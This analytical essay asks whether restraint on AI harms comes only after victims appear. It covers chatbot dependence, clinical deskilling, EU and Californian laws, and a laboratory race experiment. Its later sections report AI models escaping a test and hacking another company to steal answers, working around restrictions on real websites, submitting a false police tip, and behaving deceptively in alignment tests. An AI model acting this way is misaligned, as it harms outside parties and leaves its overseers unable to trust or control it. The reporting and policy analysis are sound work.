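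These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. A user who asks a chatbot to write a message to her partner may agree with every word of it. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, because a user who regrets her decision a month later may never tell the chatbot.

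The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or users may have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models improved, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of those they rated.

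### Why satisfied users get no warning

Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had apparently made judgements or taken actions against their own values. The low ratings are partly true by definition, because the researchers identified many of those cases by users' expressions of regret. Still, the contrast shows how people can fail to learn from experience. Unlike a person who regrets sending a message, someone with a new false belief may not realise that anything went wrong, and may think the chatbot has helped her see the truth.

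Users' satisfaction can mislead developers too, as it did when OpenAI trained an overly flattering update partly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to invite dependence, choosing the answers this model scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the problem.

AI can remove the small failures through which people learn skills. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's programming trial, developers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the tool. Someone who always has AI may not discover which skills she has lost. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes accountants who had relied on software for more than a decade. When it was removed, many had forgotten how to do certain routine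 tasks.

As with slow harm in Bonn, these people experience the gain long before the loss. Regular work without AI would let them feel the loss while they could still correct it. Rosenbluth notes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that pilots who fly with autopilot already get special training to keep up their skills. It is unknown whether similar training would protect doctors, since no clinical trial has yet shown that any strategy prevents deskilling, according to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*.

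### What hospitals, employers and developers have done

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in 2019, two years before the Polish centres introduced AI. The society's curriculum for using AI safely appeared in its journal in 2026. The warning showed foresight, but issuing a warning or a curriculum requires little sacrifice from anyone.

In mid-2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo) reported a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers were still discussing how to preserve expertise. By 29 October, hospitals were adding safeguards to protect doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). But two weeks later, Eric Poon of Duke Health was still asking which skills doctors needed to retain (Tanner, *Will AI make doctors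 better—or make them less skilled?*, 2026).

There is little public evidence that software employers limit AI use to protect skills. The benefits of AI are easier for them to see than a loss of skill. In Choudhuri's *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 37% described doing work they couldn't do before. Some also reported learning new skills with AI, so its overall effect on skill could be positive.

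Anthropic published its programming trial and its analysis of Claude conversations in January 2026, although both reflected badly on products like its own. It was open about the harm it measured, but disclosing harm is different from holding back from it. The conversation study suggests remedies to research further, such as having the chatbot check in with users occasionally, but does not announce a change to Claude.

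These responses show that people can recognise a harm before any victim comes forward, but they contain much less evidence of anyone giving up a benefit to prevent it. That fits the claim that people hold back only after they have felt a harm. However, the evidence of lasting skill loss is also weak, and a hospital that turned off useful software because of one disputed study might harm its patients.

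### Losing influence step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose influence to AI in small steps. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices have less influence. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and economic growth could hide it.

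An obvious reply is that people would notice the harm and correct it. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, makes a similar point about medicine in Tanner's article. He once feared that young surgeons trained on robots would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says better technology eventually let them handle many complications without opening it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that correcting one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays citizens who have lost their jobs. The citizens keep an income, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose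 influence.

The studies of skill and judgement partly support both sides. Users rated risky conversations highly, which supports the worry that people may welcome a loss of influence while it happens. But severe cases were rare, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss. Researchers also detected a possible decline in Poland within months, which suggests that societies can notice slow harms if someone measures them. None of these studies tested whether governments or economies would stop serving people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, say that this larger scenario could occur with or without the individual harms they measured.

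Loss of skill may also become harder to notice. The Polish researchers could compare doctors' results with their results from before AI arrived. Doctors who train with AI from the start will have no such record, and if every hospital adopts AI, there will be no colleagues working without it to compare them with.

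## Laws on AI harm written before and after victims appeared

A hospital or software company that holds back alone may lose out to competitors that don't. A law can remove that disadvantage by binding all of them, but lawmakers have to decide how much harm they need to see before they act. The European Union (EU) proposed a ban on manipulative AI before chatbots were in mass use. California passed a law on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, after teenagers had died. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, followed a sudden wave of abuse.

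| Stage | EU ban on manipulation | California's SB 243 | EU ban on nudification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings | 2019 | 2020 | From 2017, as the tools spread |
| First documented harm | Alleged harm from chatbots, after the proposal | A death in February 2024, public from October | By 2023 |
| Proposal | April 2021 | January 2025 | January–March 2026 |
| Adoption | June 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
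| Application | February 2025 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
| Enforcement | From August 2026, no known penalty | Private lawsuits; yearly reports from July 2027 | Requests for information on the first day |

### A ban on manipulation that came first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. In 2019, its expert group had warned that AI could influence people through processes they do not notice. The proposal banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

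The European Parliament considered the first draft too narrow and added manipulative and deceptive techniques in 2023. Millions of people were already using chatbots by then, so only the first draft relied purely on foresight. Still, the EU adopted the final text in June 2024, four months before the first prominent lawsuit over a companion chatbot.

*Prohibited practices*, guidance from Germany's AI regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a ban on selling or using AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also "causes or is reasonably likely to cause the persons significant harm", so regulators can act before anyone has been harmed.

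The Act's preamble adds that such harm can build up over time, so the ban can in principle cover gradual harm, but proving it would be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. A user who confides in a chatbot a little more each month may never make a decision that a court could examine.

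The ban took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. But the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act only 18 months later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The first reported use of the new powers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under the manipulation ban.

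This history is evidence that lawmakers can write a rule before they see victims. It is much weaker evidence that companies hold back. Some may have dropped manipulative features to comply, but they would have had little reason to announce it.

### California's law on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its product had contributed to his death. Three months later, the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243. Garcia campaigned and testified for it. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI while legislators were considering the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

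Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in California have had to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
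- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires a detailed protocol for suicide, the harm that families had described, but little more than the reminder for minors to address emotional dependence. Legislators removed an earlier requirement that companies take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back. Typical use in the experiment by Fang and colleagues would not have triggered the three-hour reminder, since even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

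OpenAI's staff had discussed attachment to companion apps in 2020, so lawmakers could have acted on warnings much earlier. When the bill passed, no court had decided whether chatbots had caused the deaths, but Garcia could tell legislators what had happened to her son.

### Character.AI's path to bankruptcy

Character.AI added protections in steps. It announced new safety features when Garcia sued, and a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, days after two Texas families filed another suit. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change.

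The limit on minors went well beyond the new law, which allows them to use companion chatbots. The company lost users as a result, so the limit was a sacrifice, although it may have reduced the risk of further lawsuits. The timing supports the claim that experiencing harm encourages restraint. But it can't show whether the deaths, the legal costs or the prospect of stricter laws moved the company, because all these pressures were growing at the same time.

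In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuits or the loss of young users caused it. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running, so the product may survive the company's failure.

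### The ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools had harmed people for years before the EU banned them. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of the technology to 2017. Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) describes repeated scandals, including an outcry in Spain in 2023 over fake nude images of girls. Yet the AI Act of 2024 did not ban the tools, and neither did the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU rules.

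At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began generating sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were 3 million sexually explicit images and another 20,000 depicting child sexual abuse, according to Eunews. By mid-January the European Parliament had announced it would push for a ban, and its committees approved one on 18 March by 101 votes to 9.

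Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that 423 members supported the package in the final vote, 57 opposed it and 174 abstained. The ban became law in July and took effect on 2 December.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the sale and use of AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general-purpose tools if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Lawmakers wrote the ban after seeing victims, but a company can break it before anyone has used its product to hurt somebody.

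The change of approach was deliberate. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said removing images after the harm was "not nearly enough".

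On the first day of the EU ban on AI nudification tools, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reports that the Belgian parliament still had to approve the necessary law and had set no date for the vote.

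### How much faster was the response to visible abuse?

How long lawmakers took to respond depends on which event is counted as the start. The EU took about 11 months from the Grok scandal to the day its ban applied. California took a little over 14 months from Garcia's lawsuit and 22 months from her son's death. But the EU took more than three years if the count starts with the Spanish outcry in 2023. People suffered visible harm during that time, and it had not been enough to produce a ban.

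Once proposed, the two rules took a similar time to come into force. SB 243 took effect about 11 months after it was introduced, and the European Parliament's ban began ten and a half months after its announcement. Most of the difference in timing came from how quickly each harm got onto the agenda.

Grok's images spread in public, and their victims, who had not chosen to use the tool, had every reason to complain. Conversations with a companion chatbot are private, and some of its users defend it. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports a panel on what kinds of shock lead to regulation, where Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said that harm to children from chatbots was hard to spot and its causes hard to prove. He added that with social media, the evidence had to come from whistleblowers and companies' internal studies.

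Supporters of the ban also had a bill to attach it to, because the EU was already rushing to postpone AI Act rules due to apply in August 2026. Without that bill, the ban might have taken longer to become law, even after the Grok scandal. This fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event, which helps people who already want a change, but it means that the speed of the ban doesn't reflect the effect of visible harm alone.

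### Reporting rules that wait for harm

Lawmakers can foresee a danger and still write rules under which regulators hear about it too late. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it.

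Here, "likely" refers to what caused the harm, not to whether harm will occur. The European Commission's draft guidance on the rule, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain kinds of damage, such as death or serious harm to health. The Act therefore lets regulators ban a manipulative system when harm is only likely, but it usually requires companies to report an incident only after harm has happened.

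*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared this definition with the one in SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models that Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must harm have happened? | Yes, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights | Usually; an exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control |
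| How much harm? | "Serious" harm, with no measurable level | For a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Do many small harms add up? | The Act mentions harm at scale but gives no method for adding it up | No |

Lawmakers passed SB 53 without waiting for an AI catastrophe, but most of its reporting requirements apply only after someone has been harmed. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

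Gomez and colleagues argue that such requirements lead authorities to miss incidents. They developed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed group's use of Claude for cyber-espionage.

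The criteria were harder to apply to gradual or scattered harms. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might have looked like a moderate incident by itself. The case qualified only because the criteria allowed the researchers to group incidents with the same cause. The researchers escalated psychological harm from chatbots in the same way. Even then, neither case reached the required severity in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the researchers relied partly on their own judgement.

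The study did not apply the EU or Californian rules to the ten cases or measure delays. Its conclusions about those laws come from reading them. Other assessors might also have classified the cases differently. But if a company has to report only after harm occurs, its report cannot warn anyone beforehand.

Gomez and colleagues would require reports of a few dangers before any harm is confirmed. This would apply when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. For instance, if a chatbot helps a user make a biological weapon, the developer can see the conversation but not what the user does next. Public health rules similarly require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

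Emotional dependence needs a different kind of trigger, because some users are always suffering from it and an alarm set off by any case would never stop. The researchers propose that companies measure such harms continuously and report unusual or sustained increases, much as banks track losses from fraud. This first requires agreement on definitions and a baseline. Regulators would also need an absolute limit, because if they treated the current level of dependence as normal, they could overlook harm that was already too common.

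Counting reports is a poor substitute for such measurements. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that reported incidents can rise because a product has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become interested. In 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, they found an average reporting delay of 170 days, so even accidents on public roads could be missing from the database for months.

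### When it makes sense to wait

Suppose lawmakers can restrict a product now or wait a year for better evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the net harm an early rule would prevent in that year, and *C* the benefit people would lose if the product turned out to be harmless. Acting now is better on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If the chance of harm is 20%, an early rule is worthwhile if *H* is more than four times *C*. Banning a popular product makes *C* large, so it needs much stronger evidence than a safeguard with a small *C*. Most disagreement about waiting is over what these terms should include.

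People who favour waiting point out that a mistaken rule can last far longer than a year, which increases *C*. Early rules can also be too narrow, like the first draft of the manipulation ban, which covered only subliminal techniques. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Its regulation also says that complying had become more burdensome than expected. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

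Waiting for harm does not guarantee a careful rule. EDRi also criticised the nudification ban as rushed and possibly too broad, although the harm had been known for years. Lawmakers had only a few months to work out the details after a scandal gave them a strong reason to act. EDRi feared that companies would remove lawful adult content or information about sexual health to be safe. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported the ban but called for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The final text answers part of the criticism by limiting the ban to realistic images and requiring only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose tools.

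EDRi also objects that scandals determine which victims lawmakers notice. The EU still allows supposed emotion-recognition AI in policing and migration, where the people affected get less attention. Waiting for visible harm can therefore produce a biased set of rules even if each rule is well written.

The case against waiting is strongest when harm is irreversible, most clearly when someone dies, because *H* then includes losses long after the year is over. Some technology is also impossible to recall. Köver notes that people can download open image generators such as Stable Diffusion, run them on their own computers and modify them. The EU makes anyone who removes the safeguards responsible for the result, but it has to find that person before it can enforce the rule.

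EDRi warns that high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 may escape the new obligations unless their makers change them substantially. Companies would then have a reason to release products before the deadline, and a rule meant to give them time to prepare would leave some people unprotected for longer.

Delaying a law is useful only if the delay produces evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Newsom's request, recommends that lawmakers use forecasts, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. It also recommends a system for reporting harm after release, since no safety policy can prevent all harm. Laws can require such measurements long before there is enough evidence for a ban. SB 243 requires them only for crisis referrals, so its first reports in 2027 will not show whether users have become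 more dependent on their chatbots.

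## AI developers: a laboratory race and real decisions to hold back

Few laws yet specify when a company must stop training an AI model or keep it off the market, so developers mostly decide for themselves, under pressure from their rivals. In a recent experiment that simulated a simplified version of this situation, participants seemed to respond more to their rival than to the size of the danger. Real companies have held back several times, sometimes before any harm occurred and sometimes after.

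### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han matched people online in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won £2, or the two split it if they tied.

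An unsafe move also earned 2.8 pence more than a safe one in that round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a "setback" could wipe out everything a player had earned in it. Only players who had won or tied faced this risk, which was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

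The table shows what each player would earn on average if both always made the same kind of move, and how often participants played unsafe.

| Cap on the risk | Both always unsafe | Both always safe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.22 | £1.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £0.54 | £1.18 | 56% |
| 90% | £0.14 | £1.18 | 56% |

With the lowest cap, two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones, so players had little reason to hold back. With the higher caps, both would have done far better by staying safe, but each had a strong incentive to play unsafe. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe move would win the whole prize instead of half. Even with a 90% cap, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99.

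### What the players responded to

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but the main analysis of 338 people showed no difference. A selfish player had reason to treat the two caps differently. Of the four simple strategies the researchers compared, only starting safe and then copying the rival was stable at 90%, whereas starting unsafe was stable at 60%.

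People played unsafe more often with the 10% cap, but this comparison is weaker. The researchers added that version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in unsafe play was not significant in a model that adjusted for nationality and for the link between players in the same pair. People's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe play either.

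The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have settled into unsafe play without either player reacting to the other's latest move.

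The paper's title blames unsafe play on falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe than players who were ahead. The difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate went the other way, with players who were behind less likely to play unsafe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and describe the results as associations, not proof of cause and effect.

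Even if the pattern is real, fear may not be the reason for it. In the experiment, a setback could not affect the loser, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 2.8 pence per round at no risk. But an accident can ruin a real company whatever its place in the race.

### A danger nobody could learn from

The experiment tests how people respond to a stated danger. It cannot show whether experiencing harm makes them hold back, because each person ran only one race and any setback came after the last move. After every round, the screen showed each player how much risk she had built up. Players in Bonn had no comparable figure for the deductions still to come. Even with their risk on screen, people in the race played unsafe more than half the time. Every player saw the risk figure, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing it reduced unsafe play.

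An unsafe player also risked only her own earnings, while an AI accident can harm people who have no stake in the company. Real developers may therefore have less selfish reason to be careful than these players did. But they also have reputations to protect, can talk to each other and face regulators. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could stop unsafe moves from spreading between rivals, but they did not test any of these.

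### Holding back before any harm

Companies' public decisions give some evidence on what the experiment left out. The table lists eight of them.

| Date | Decision | What prompted it | Had harm or an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic keeps its first chatbot off the market | Worry about safety and about starting a race | No |
| February 2025 | Anthropic briefly delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A warning from its safety team | No |
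| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on stricter protections | It could not rule out a dangerous capability | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its models hacked another company | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Two incidents involving its models | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Not from this model |
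| October 2026 | Anthropic suspends live internet access in its evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | Yes |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next training run | A higher safety standard, according to its chief executive | Earlier incidents, but none that it gave as a reason |

The list can show that restraint sometimes comes before harm, but not how often. It includes only decisions that became public, and most of them come from a company that advertises its caution.

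Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose not to release it because he worried about the consequences and did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its own release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was.

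Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back counts against the claim that developers must experience harm before they show restraint. Claude had not hurt anyone, and TIME estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The company could not have known the cost in advance, because nobody foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. The race began anyway, so the case also shows that one company may achieve little by holding back alone.

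The next case, a much smaller one, came in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that rivals were hurrying to release their own models and that Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, which took almost a week and delayed the release slightly. They showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared.

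Anthropic had prepared for this with a policy that sets safety levels for its models. At the second level, a model may give instructions for making such weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. At the third, it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make them, so it needs stronger security and filters that block dangerous answers. If Anthropic can't provide these immediately, it must weaken the model or postpone its release.

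In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its third-level protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company reversed the usual burden of proof by acting before anyone had shown that the danger was real. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4, so it gave up less than it had in 2022.

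A policy written in advance lets a company set its limits before it has a finished product to sell, but rivals can still affect those limits. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without such safeguards. Similarly, players in the laboratory race were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had.

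### The hacking incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test, which nobody had told them to do.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both companies also introduced automatic monitoring. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the activity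 if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

These pauses support the claim that experiencing harm helps developers hold back. Safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, but the two companies paused only after their own models had misbehaved. The AI commentator Roon welcomed the pauses and suggested that next time companies should act before losing control of a model.

It is harder to say that experience outweighed warning, because the companies learned more from the incidents than they had from the warnings. OpenAI learned that its own test environment could fail, and both companies traced part of the problem to the way they reward models during training. A safety drill that exposed the same weaknesses might have led to the same pauses. The harm also fell mainly on Hugging Face, so OpenAI experienced mostly embarrassment and a loss of trust.

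Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to look careful. Anthropic may also have found it easier to announce a pause once OpenAI had done so. Players in the laboratory race behaved similarly, but two companies that suffer similar incidents might pause at about the same time without influencing each other.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for slowing "at some point in the future". Supporting a future limit requires little of a company today. The support can still be sincere, because a company may be willing to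 slow down only if the others must too.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to slow down in a way outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Tests, false tips and internet access

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

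OpenAI shelved the model before the public could use it, because of a danger measured in tests. But two months earlier, in the Hugging Face incident, its models had gone far beyond their task, and that experience may have made managers take the test results more seriously. One decision is not enough to tell whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model a year before. The company probably gave up little, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

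In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after incidents whose impact it called minimal. The company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic had already cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by early September.

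A company can't learn from a harm until it notices it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable. The website had marked the tip as spam, so there was no injured person to complain. Anthropic had to find the problem in its own records, as a hospital does when its doctors slowly lose a skill.

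### A delay without a new incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

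If that is right, the decision came from foresight, but it is still weak evidence against the claim that developers hold back only after experiencing harm. Anthropic had been through several incidents since July, and these could have changed its standards even if none of them directly caused the delay. Its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is better evidence because it came before any such experience.

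It is uncertain how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, during the delay. But it accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

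WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not prove that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing.

The benefit to everyone else may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. Much of Anthropic's progress continues because it keeps doing research during the six weeks.

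Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

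These forecasts are very uncertain, and they cover only how long the danger is postponed. Six weeks of work on security could make theft of the model less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. The low estimate does not contradict Amodei, because a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals through a delay that barely slows the field as a whole.

### Whether "warning shots" lead to action

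Many people who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. They disagree about whether governments need one before they will act. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect politicians to accept strict and costly measures only after harmful incidents or near misses. Some security experts told Kahn and Forlini that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", referring to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. That accident frightened people and led to much stricter safety rules, though it released little radiation and caused no mass casualties.

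The Hugging Face incident quickly led to demands for action. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, regular mandatory safety tests and international cooperation. But the US government had started to change course before July. Donald Trump's administration came into office wanting little AI regulation, but in April Anthropic presented its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed security officials and financial regulators.

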